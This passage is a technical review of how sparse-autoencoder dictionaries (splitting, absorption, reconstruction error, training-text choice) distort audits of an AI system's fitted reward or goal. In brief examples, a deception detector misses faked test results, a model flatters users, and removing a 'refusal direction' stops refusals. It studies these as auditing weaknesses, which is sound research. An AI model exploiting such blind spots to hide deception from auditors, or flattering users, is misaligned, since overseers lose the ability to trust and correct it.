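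A new seed can also produce unmatched features, so some of the novel ones might have nothing to do with size. Leask and colleagues checked this by comparing dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of features had a partner above 0.7, so most of the 43% is probably due to size. The 94% is higher than most figures from the retraining experiments, but it fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that SAEs with an activity penalty are the most repeatable.

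The threshold was lower for Gemma 2 2B, where the boundary between helpful and harmful additions was about 0.4 with two dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. A similarity of 0.7 may therefore not mean the same thing in every network. This is also a reason for caution about the retraining experiments, which used the 0.7 threshold for several models.

### Features built from other features

Some reconstruction features were close to several features of the smaller dictionary, which suggested that the larger dictionary had combined them. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an ordinary SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. It represented each of the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries with about four of its 2,304 meta-features.

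The "Einstein" feature broke down into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. On average, the meta-features resembled the features of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced the meta-features with their closest matches from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

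The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. In a second test, a language model read the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and had to pick that feature from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-features are clearly related to the original feature, but 45% of the variance is unexplained, so they don't fully account for a feature like "Einstein". The meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity setting, so a different meta-SAE might give different parts.

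The geometry also doesn't show whether the network processes Einstein as a combination of German and scientist. The "Einstein" direction could lie near the directions for those two concepts because the words occur in similar texts, while later layers still respond to Einstein in particular. In that case the larger dictionary's feature would be the better unit.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a dictionary that is both complete and atomic, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones combine them. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing by task. Their tests give some support for this, since the best size for detecting a concept with one feature varied between datasets. They acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and that their methods do not identify canonical units or which size to use.

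A rewritten reward has the same ambiguity. The weight of the "Einstein" feature is $w \cdot d_i$, and if $d_i$ is approximately a sum of meta-features, the weight is approximately the sum of their weights. A scorecard over the larger dictionary lists only this total, so a positive weight on "Einstein" could come from a preference for science, for famous people, or for capital letters.

### A goal over colors and shapes

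Composition is a more serious problem when a reward is fitted over features, because it can change what the reward predicts. Leask and colleagues' colored shapes can be described with either six features for the colors and shapes or nine for their combinations. Suppose blue circles and blue squares earn 1, all red and green shapes earn 0, and the reward data contain no blue triangles.

With six features, every set of weights that fits the data exactly predicts 1 for the blue triangle. Red triangles earn the same as red circles and red squares, so being a triangle makes no difference. Being blue adds 1 to a circle and to a square, so it must add 1 to a triangle too. A light penalty barely changes this prediction.

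Over nine features, the "blue triangle" feature is never active in the data, so any weight on it fits equally well. The penalty then sets it to 0, and the fitted reward for a blue triangle is 0. (If the fit includes a free constant, a Gaussian prior gives 0.25, the average reward in the data.)

A third dictionary might contain both levels, fifteen features in total. The prediction then also depends on the prior. A sparse prior puts all the weight on "blue", because one weight of 1 has a higher prior probability than two, while a Gaussian prior spreads it over "blue" and the combinations.

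| Dictionary | Blue triangle, sparse prior | Blue triangle, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| Three colors and three shapes | 1 | 1 |
| Nine combinations | 0 | 0 |
| All fifteen features | 1 | 0.625 |

All these fits match the eight kinds of object in the data. The system may like blue things, or it may like only blue circles and blue squares, and the data fit both. Someone who used only the first dictionary would report a general preference for blue and might never learn that the data didn't establish it.

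The same could happen with a trait that an auditor cares about. Suppose a language model's training rewarded flattery about users' poems and code, and didn't reward honest comments on poems, code or medical plans. A reward fitted over a dictionary with one feature for flattery predicts that the model will also flatter users about their medical plans. A reward fitted over a dictionary with a separate feature for each combination of behavior and topic doesn't predict this, so the auditor may wrongly conclude that medical advice is safe.

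Rewriting an existing reward avoids this problem. If the reward is linear in the activations and gives 1 for blue, the formula $w \cdot d_i$ gives the "blue triangle" feature a weight of 1, because that feature's direction contains blue. This holds even if no one has seen a blue triangle. The reward may still generalize badly, but not because of the dictionary.

### Why general features develop exceptions

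Feature names at least hint at splitting or composition. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a subtler problem, feature absorption, in which a feature that appears to detect a general concept can fail to activate on cases where a more specific feature activates instead.

Absorption occurs when one concept implies another. For example, if a token is the word "short", it starts with S. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular unit vectors *g* and *u*. The activation for "short" is then *g* + *u*. The natural dictionary has one feature for each direction, and both are active on "short", with a total activity of 2.

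A sparser dictionary can give exactly the same reconstruction. It changes the decoder direction of the "short" feature to *g* + *u*, so that this feature represents both the first letter and the word. It also changes the encoder direction of the "starts with S" feature to *g* − *u*. That feature still has an activation of *g* · (*g* − *u*) = 1 on other S words, but its activation on "short" is (*g* + *u*) · (*g* − *u*) = 0, which reduces the total activity on "short" from 2 to 1.

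Chanin and colleagues prove that training is drawn toward the second dictionary. They define a family of dictionaries between the two, with a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

$$e_1 = g - \delta u, \qquad d_1 = g, \qquad e_2 = u, \qquad d_2 = u + \delta g$$

Every dictionary in this family reconstructs both kinds of word perfectly. The total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, so the loss falls as δ grows, at a rate proportional to how often "short" occurs. The proof counts only the activations and ignores the length of the decoder directions, which the penalty in Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs included. Absorption still lowers the penalty when the length counts, but by less. The penalty on "short" then falls from 2 to about 1.41, because the combined direction has a length of √2.

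In a TopK SAE, only K features can be active at once, so absorption frees a slot for another feature and lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a BatchTopK SAE on artificial data with twelve features.

They also showed in artificial data that the hierarchy causes absorption. When four perpendicular features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When one feature appeared only together with another, absorption occurred between those two, but the SAE still recovered the other two perfectly.

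Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its SAE feature activated at 0.22 instead of 1 on typical inputs that also contained the specific concept, and did not activate at all if the general feature was slightly weaker than usual. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the activation was 0.67. Real concepts probably have such irregularities, so partial absorption may be as common as full absorption.

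### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real networks, Chanin and colleagues studied first letters, because every word has a known right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a new word, and they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the new word's first letter from the activations. They then searched all the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for SAE features that did the same job, and found none that detected first letters as well as the probe did.

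In one dictionary for layer 3, the best feature for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most S words but not on "short", which the model can spell. A feature for variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it was about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

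The researchers then tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's confidence about the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. When they first removed the part of the "short" feature that lies along the probe's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had this effect. So the information that "short" starts with S passed through a feature that an observer would label "short".

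Chanin and colleagues also found ordinary splitting, which differs from absorption. One dictionary had two features for the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. Both are easy to identify, and together they cover the concept. To separate the two effects, the researchers first collected all the features that clearly improved detection of a letter. They counted a word as absorbed only if all of these features were inactive, the probe still detected the letter, and a single other feature that pointed slightly in the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.

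"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and its own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features, though researchers might choose these settings to get more specific and readable features. The paper's measure probably understates absorption, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorption. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about a token's first letter to another position in the text.

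Later researchers have mostly used a version from the SAEBench suite. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that this version drops the intervention on the model and instead measures how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. It therefore works at every layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed information, and its rates aren't directly comparable with those of Chanin and colleagues.

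*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts. It reports the average share of the signal that other features supply separately from full absorption, where the main features are silent and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the signal. The other evidence is narrow, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a new hierarchical design, also measures absorption on first letters. Spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy because a word always has the same first letter, and nobody has shown that concepts such as honesty are absorbed at similar rates.

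### An absorbed "lion" in a goal

Suppose a reward gives 1 to every word that begins with L, and that the dictionary has a feature for "begins with L" and one for "lion". Without absorption, both are active on "lion". With absorption, only the "lion" feature is active there, and its direction includes the direction for the letter. Each dictionary gives the following results when the reward is rewritten, and when it is fitted from data that contain many L words:

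| Case | Weight on "begins with L" | Weight on "lion" | Reward for "lemon" | Reward for "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, no absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewritten, absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted without lions in the data, no absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted without lions in the data, absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fitted with lions in the data, absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

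Rewriting keeps the values correct but moves all the credit for the word "lion" to the "lion" feature. A reader would wrongly conclude that the system rewards words that begin with L and, separately, rewards lions. If someone then removed the "begins with L" feature from the sum, as Beigi and colleagues do with features they consider harmful, the reward for "lion" would not change.

A probe for the concept avoids this, because $w \cdot g$ gives the reward's weight on the letter's direction without a dictionary. But a probe needs labeled examples, and researchers use SAEs partly to find concepts that nobody thought to label.

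When the reward is fitted over features, absorption changes the values too. If the data contain no lions, they don't determine the weight of the "lion" feature, so the penalty sets it to 0 and the reward for "lion" is lost. Partial absorption would remove only part of this reward. If the "begins with L" feature had an activation of 0.22 on "lion", as in the artificial data, the fitted reward for "lion" would be 0.22.

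This resembles the blue triangle but is harder to detect, because the dictionary does contain the general feature. Its label is "begins with L", its strongest examples are all L words, and nothing in the scorecard indicates that "lion" is an exception. Chanin and colleagues warn about this problem in detectors of bias or deception. A reward might penalize deception in general, while the dictionary's "deception" feature might not activate on faked test results because a feature for fake test results has absorbed those cases. If the preference data contain no such cases, the fitted goal would appear to penalize deception but would give faked results no penalty.

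### Matryoshka SAEs and similar designs

Chanin and colleagues doubted that adjusting the size or sparsity of SAEs would solve the problem, and suggested changing how SAEs learn. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that these distortions come from a short-sighted training objective and aren't a fundamental limit of SAEs. Their conclusion can be read as a reply to Leask and colleagues' paper, which two of them had also worked on.

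A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 features in nested groups of the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and all of them. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from later features, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

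Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and *M* is the list of group sizes. The full loss also has a small extra term. Suppose "begins with L" is among the first 2,048 features and "lion" comes later. If the general feature did not activate on "lion", the full dictionary could reconstruct the word just as well, but the smaller groups would miss the first letter whenever the word appeared. The loss therefore favors keeping the general feature active when the two features are in different groups, but it still favors absorption within a group.

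With 40 features active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one feature per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions were also less similar to each other, which suggests less composition. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse.

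In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 features had a feature for words about girls and women, including names. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" because another feature covered that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had a feature for "Lily", but its general feature still responded to the name.

Despite these gains, the Matryoshka SAE explained less of the variance than BatchTopK (70% compared with 72%), so a rewritten reward may have a somewhat larger error term. It also took about 50% longer to train. The group sizes are another choice that the network doesn't determine. The smallest group has only 2,048 features, so it should also be prone to feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features mixes correlated concepts.

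The evidence that Matryoshka features are better overall is weaker than the evidence about absorption. *SAEBench* (2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of its eight measures when 40 to 200 features were active, and often had no advantage above 200. Two of the five were SCR and TPP, the measures Chanin's later audit found unreliable. Chanin left the absorption measure out of that audit because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant as a general score.

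Tests with known features disagree about how well Matryoshka SAEs recover them. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although their reconstruction was poor. Matryoshka SAEs did worse when few features were active, apparently because many of their features had died. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark and found the reverse. The average similarity between true and learned features was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK with 20 active features, and 0.38 and 0.83 with 100. They carried over the training settings from their own experiments, which may explain the conflict, but nobody has established the cause. For now, a Matryoshka dictionary is a reasonable way to reduce absorption, but using one doesn't prove that a description of the network's goal uses the network's own features.

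SAEBench also found that standard ReLU SAEs, the most repeatable design across seeds in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, did worse on absorption than every other design. An auditor who chose a design for its agreement across seeds could end up with more absorption, and the same exceptions might well reappear in every run.

Researchers have tried other remedies. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) breaks up the patterns of co-occurring words in the training text that encourage absorption, and reports less absorption on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which recovered the true features poorly on SynthSAEBench.

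Keeping general features active can also go too far. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for the opposite loss, in which a dictionary represents several specific concepts only by what they share. Suppose a text mentions apples, bananas and pears, and each differs from the general "fruit" direction by an amount α. Using only the "fruit" feature adds an error of α² for each of the *k* fruits but saves *k* − 1 active features, each of which costs λ. The general feature alone is therefore cheaper when

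$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above that, a rewritten reward's preference for apples over pears would be in its error term, so a scorecard over features wouldn't show it.

A dictionary that keeps both the general and the specific feature active on the same input makes a fitted goal ambiguous in a different way. Suppose the data show that a system prefers "lion" to "zebra" and contain no other words that begin with L. With a dictionary that has absorption, only the "lion" feature is active on "lion", so it gets all the weight and "lemon" gets 0. With a Matryoshka dictionary, "begins with L" is active too, and a Gaussian prior splits the weight equally between the two features, so "lemon" gets half the reward of "lion". The same data therefore imply a narrow preference with one dictionary and a partly general preference with the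 other. Testing whether the system also prefers "lemon" to "zebra" would show which is right.

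## What dictionaries leave out: reconstruction error and the choice of training data

In most of the examples so far, the dictionary contained what the reward needed but divided it awkwardly. Every real SAE also leaves out part of each activation. The language-model dictionaries described so far miss about 10% to 35% of the variance. An auditor can learn little about a fitted goal from these percentages, because the goal may depend on the missing part.

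### How a small error can erase a reward

Suppose a network's activations vary along 1,000 perpendicular directions, with a variance of 1 along each, and two dictionaries each explain 90% of the total variance. The first loses a tenth of the variance along every direction. The second reconstructs 900 directions perfectly and ignores the other 100. If a reward depends on just one of these directions, the first dictionary loses a tenth of the reward's variance, while the second loses all of it if the direction is among the 100 it ignores and none otherwise.

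Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which makes the total even less informative. Suppose ten directions have a variance of 90 each and the other 990 have a variance of 0.1 each. A dictionary that reconstructs only the ten explains 90% of the variance but misses any reward that depends on one of the other 990. If it also reconstructed 900 of those, it would explain 99% but still miss a reward that depends on one of the last 90.

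In general, let *C* be the covariance matrix of the activations and *E* the average of $\varepsilon\varepsilon^{\top}$, where ε is the reconstruction error. Then

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(E)}{\mathrm{tr}(C)}, \qquad \text{relative error in the reward} = \frac{w^{\top} E\, w}{w^{\top} C\, w}$$

The trace, tr, adds up the variance along all directions, so the first ratio depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. The second depends only on the reward direction *w*. If there is little variance along *w*, the first ratio can be low even if the reconstruction loses the reward completely.

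The same holds for any linear readout of an activation, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. The paper adds a term to the SAE's loss that penalizes disagreement between a readout fitted on the original activations and one fitted on the reconstructions. The term can treat all directions equally or favor a subspace that the researcher chooses in advance. Beigi and colleagues' penalty on $w \cdot \varepsilon$ is similar, but it protects a single direction. This works for rewriting a reward, because *w* is already known. Someone who fits a reward over features doesn't know *w*, so they can't single it out. The usual SAE objective, a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty, protects no direction in particular, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it.

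Even a perfect reconstruction can be misleading about the reward. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that vary along only one direction *v*, so that each is a multiple *a* of *v*. A TopK SAE that allows two or more active features can reconstruct them exactly in infinitely many ways. For instance, it can use two features that point 80 degrees away from *v* on opposite sides. When *a* is positive, both have an activation of about 2.9*a*, and their sideways parts cancel. If the reward is the amount of *v*, each feature gets a weight of only 0.17, so ranking features by weight would put them near the bottom, although together they supply the whole reward. A second SAE can reconstruct the same activations using a different sideways direction, so that its features are nearly perpendicular to the first SAE's. Removing one feature of a pair adds a sideways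 error to the reconstruction almost three times as large as the original activation.

### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction error is far from random. Random error would matter less, because in 1,000 dimensions it has on average only a thousandth of its squared length along any given direction. Engels et al. ran about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B through publicly released SAEs and fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation. On held-out activations, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear function of the activation also predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

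Shrinkage could explain part of the predicted error, since the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give a value close to 1. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

If a matrix *B* predicts the error from the activation, then $w \cdot \varepsilon$ is roughly $(B^{\top} w) \cdot x$, so the part of a reward that the dictionary loses is partly a linear function of the activation. Someone fitting a reward over features could recover this linear part by adding a linear term in *x* to the weighted sum. The term would not correspond to named features, but its size would show how much of the reward they had missed. Engels and colleagues suggest a related change to the SAE itself, adding a small set of directions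 that are always available alongside the sparse features.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant for a given number of active features. In other layers, the unpredictable part shrank a little. Another version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that some of the error is "introduced error", which would come from the SAE and not from features it has yet to learn.

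The evidence that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the reconstruction error differ in kind is suggestive but not strong. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, and it left 59% of the variance unexplained for the unpredictable part, compared with 54% for the predictable part. The features from the unpredictable part were also slightly harder to interpret. A more powerful encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. Putting either part back into the network improved its next-token predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so leaving out either one makes the predictions worse.

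Perhaps the most important result for a fitted goal is that small and large dictionaries tend to have large errors on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and found that a small dictionary's error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger one's error well. This doesn't prove that both lose the same directions, but their errors are not independent, so comparing a small dictionary with a large one doesn't give an auditor two separate checks on a difficult passage.

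Engels and colleagues also recount a dispute about how much harm these errors do. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of substituting random points equally far from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions about two to four and a half times as much, so he called the errors pathological. Stefan Heimersheim, working with Jake Mendel and then with Daniel Lee, replaced the random points with shifts along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. The network seems to be more sensitive to changes in the directions along which its activations normally vary, and SAE errors lie partly along those directions. A reward computed from activations probably depends on those directions too, so the estimate of one thousandth is too optimistic.

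### How the training text changes the dictionary

An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations its training text produces, so a concept that is rare in the text has little effect on the loss. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They trained two SAEs on the same layer with identical settings, each with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

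| Training text | Test text | Explained variance | Rise in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| General text | Conversations | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Conversations | General text | 74.2% | 0.62 |
| General text | General text | 80.8% | 0.28 |

The last column shows how much worse the model predicts the next token when it runs on the reconstruction. People often report this as a percentage of loss recovered, which was 96% in the first row, but that percentage is measured against a model whose activations at that layer are all zero. A rise of 0.39 in loss means the model typically gives the correct token about a third less probability.

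By these measures, an SAE trained on the wrong text explains six or seven percentage points less variance. The gap was much larger for one particular concept, refusal. Earlier research found a "refusal direction", the average difference between a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it makes the model stop refusing. Kissane and colleagues computed this direction from 64 pairs of requests and tried to rebuild it from a few features of each dictionary. With the general-text dictionary, they needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature from the conversation dictionary.

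The researchers looked at the three features that contributed most in each dictionary. In the conversation dictionary, two were active at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless instructions. In the general-text dictionary, one was often active at the end of the assistant's responses, one on newlines in text about chemistry, and one at the end of harmless instructions. The general-text feature closest to the refusal direction responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to detect mentions of harm more than requests for it. The researchers removed single features from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the conversation feature prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, and removing the general-text feature worked less well.

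If a reward depends on refusal, a scorecard over the conversation dictionary could have one large entry with an obvious name. A scorecard for the same reward over the general-text dictionary would have dozens of small entries, perhaps including one about newlines in chemistry texts. Before anyone looked at the preference data, a sparse prior would favor refusal as an explanation with the first dictionary and penalize it with the second.

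The text mattered more than the network. Kissane and colleagues trained another SAE on conversations, using activations from the base model, before chat training. It reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's own activations on general text. Both the inputs and the network determine what a dictionary contains, so finding a refusal feature doesn't show that the feature is prominent in the network's processing, since it may be prominent only in the text.

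Kissane and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency. Harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than other text about harm, so a dictionary of limited size is unlikely to devote a feature to them. Templeton and colleagues likewise found that a concept's chance of having its own feature depends on how often it occurs. If frequency is the cause, a much larger dictionary trained on general text might do as well, but Kissane and colleagues did not test this. They used one small model, one SAE design and one training run for each dataset, so some of the difference could be due to the random seed.

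The refusal direction is also a less certain reference point than it seemed in 2024. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal have geometrically distinct directions, although pushing activations along any of them increases refusal in much the same way. So a dictionary could miss the direction Kissane and colleagues used and still represent another kind of refusal.

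In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the training text had a real but limited effect in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. They had trained their earlier SAEs for the chat version of the model on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. They then used conversations to train new SAEs from scratch and, in other runs, to continue training the existing ones. The two methods improved the detection of harmful requests about equally, so continued training is the better choice because it takes less compute. Neither made the SAE features as good as a classifier on the raw activations. Continued training closed about half the gap, and adding the harmful requests themselves to the training text made no clear difference.

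A narrow training set also has disadvantages. A dictionary with 32,768 features and only a few concepts to learn would probably split those concepts finely or learn combinations of them, and in the table the conversation dictionary does worse on general text. Changing the training text changes which concepts the dictionary misses, and an auditor can only choose text to cover concepts that somebody already suspects are important.

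### Dictionary features against raw activations

A classifier on raw activations can use any direction in activation space. If a classifier limited to dictionary features does worse, the dictionary may have lost information. Researchers ran these comparisons to find out whether SAEs are useful, but the results are also relevant to whether a dictionary can express a goal.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained a classifier on the features of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features. They compared it with five methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They scored each classifier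 by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a practitioner would do better with SAE classifiers among the options. The practitioner chose methods on separate validation data, because picking the best of many SAE classifiers after seeing the test results would favor SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would be slightly lower than without SAEs. The researchers then tried small training sets (from 2 to 1,024 examples), unbalanced classes and wrong labels, where they expected a short list of meaningful features to help most. SAE classifiers did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

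They also tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training data, and SAE classifiers often generalized worse than logistic regression on raw activations. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUC was 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. They had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on English and completely inactive on French. A reward fitted over this feature from English data would look like a preference about living rooms but would have no effect in French.

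An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE classifiers when they used each feature's maximum over a prompt's tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found the same, as using the maximum raised the share of tasks that SAE classifiers won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the raw-activation method an equally good way to combine tokens. They also compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024, and the newer designs had no statistically significant advantage as classifiers. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

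The SAE features were still informative. One feature in a dictionary of a million seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and it conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority judgment differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabeled sentences, this one feature was more accurate than a classifier trained on the raw activations and the original labels. Logistic regression could also find the mislabeled sentences, but the researchers had noticed the problem through the SAE.

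Smith and colleagues studied a single task in more depth, one closer to what a safety auditor would want to know. Their classifiers had to detect harmful user requests, including ones with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safety training. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets with different jailbreaks. Some of the test requests looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters.

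A linear classifier on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted test data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together fitted it almost perfectly but generalized clearly worse to the shifted data than the linear classifier did. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

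This comparison alone doesn't show that information is missing. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that rotating a linear dictionary doesn't hurt a classifier with access to all the features, but a classifier limited to a single feature may do much worse. A sparse classifier may therefore fail because the dictionary has spread a concept over many features.

Smith and colleagues ran a second test that avoids this problem. They trained a linear classifier on the full SAE reconstruction, where the division into features makes no difference, and compared it with the classifier on the raw activations:

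| SAE | AUC lost, training data | AUC lost, similar test data | AUC lost, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, general text | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After continued training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On data like the training data, the reconstruction seems to preserve everything the classifier needs. With the original SAE, the loss is more than 25 times as large on shifted data. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. Alternatively, the reconstruction may keep the information, but training on reconstructions led the classifier to a direction that generalizes less well. Training a classifier on reconstructions of the shifted data would help separate these explanations. In either case, a dictionary that looks adequate on the data used for fitting can be inadequate on other data.

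The researchers list several possible reasons for the sparse classifiers' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly, important directions may be missing from the dictionary, or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. They suspect a mixture of these. After this and other negative results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but it still considers SAEs useful for exploring data. For example, they had used one to discover that only the harmless examples in an early version of the dataset contained questions.

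Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a Gemma 2 model's activations indicate whether a question is answerable. Classifiers on raw activations again did better than SAE features.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's conclusions. He argued that sparse classifiers might not generalize much better than ordinary ones even if the SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing. In that case, the experiments would test whether relying on only a few concepts helps a classifier, which isn't a question about SAEs. He thought it would be fairer to test whether people can use their understanding of the features, for instance to exclude one they recognize as irrelevant. A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but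 that a large gap implies the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse classifiers but much less so for the classifier on the reconstruction, which doesn't have to depend on a few concepts. The exact reason for the gap also matters less for fitted goals. If a reward depends on harmful intent and no small set of features in the dictionary tracks harmful intent across contexts, a sparse list of feature weights can't describe the reward correctly, even if the SAE describes the network's activations perfectly.

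### Gaps that refitting cannot reveal

Suppose a system's true reward is −2 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the dictionary has a feature for responses that mention weapons but none for refusals. In the data, half of the responses that mention weapons are refusals, and no other responses are. The best fit gives the weapons feature a weight of −1. The fitted reward penalizes mentions of weapons instead of refusals, and more data of the same kind will only make the estimate of −1 more precise. If the system later refuses to write an essay, in a response that doesn't mention weapons, the fitted reward is 0 and the true reward is −2.

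A second dictionary that also lacks refusals but has the weapons feature gives the same −1. The two fitted goals agree at all three levels (reward values, subspace and named feature), but both are wrong. Dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds or in different sizes are likely to share such gaps, because a concept too rare for one is probably too rare for another of similar size, and Engels and colleagues found that small and large dictionaries have trouble with the same tokens. An auditor could learn more by comparing dictionaries trained on different text, but two kinds of text can also share a gap.

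When a known reward is rewritten in terms of features, anyone can calculate how much of it is in the error term. That calculation isn't possible when a reward is fitted over features. In the example, the weapons feature explains 44% of the variation in the reward, but the fit doesn't show whether the other 56% is noise in the data or a missing concept. With preference data, it would be natural to blame inconsistent judges for the unexplained variation.

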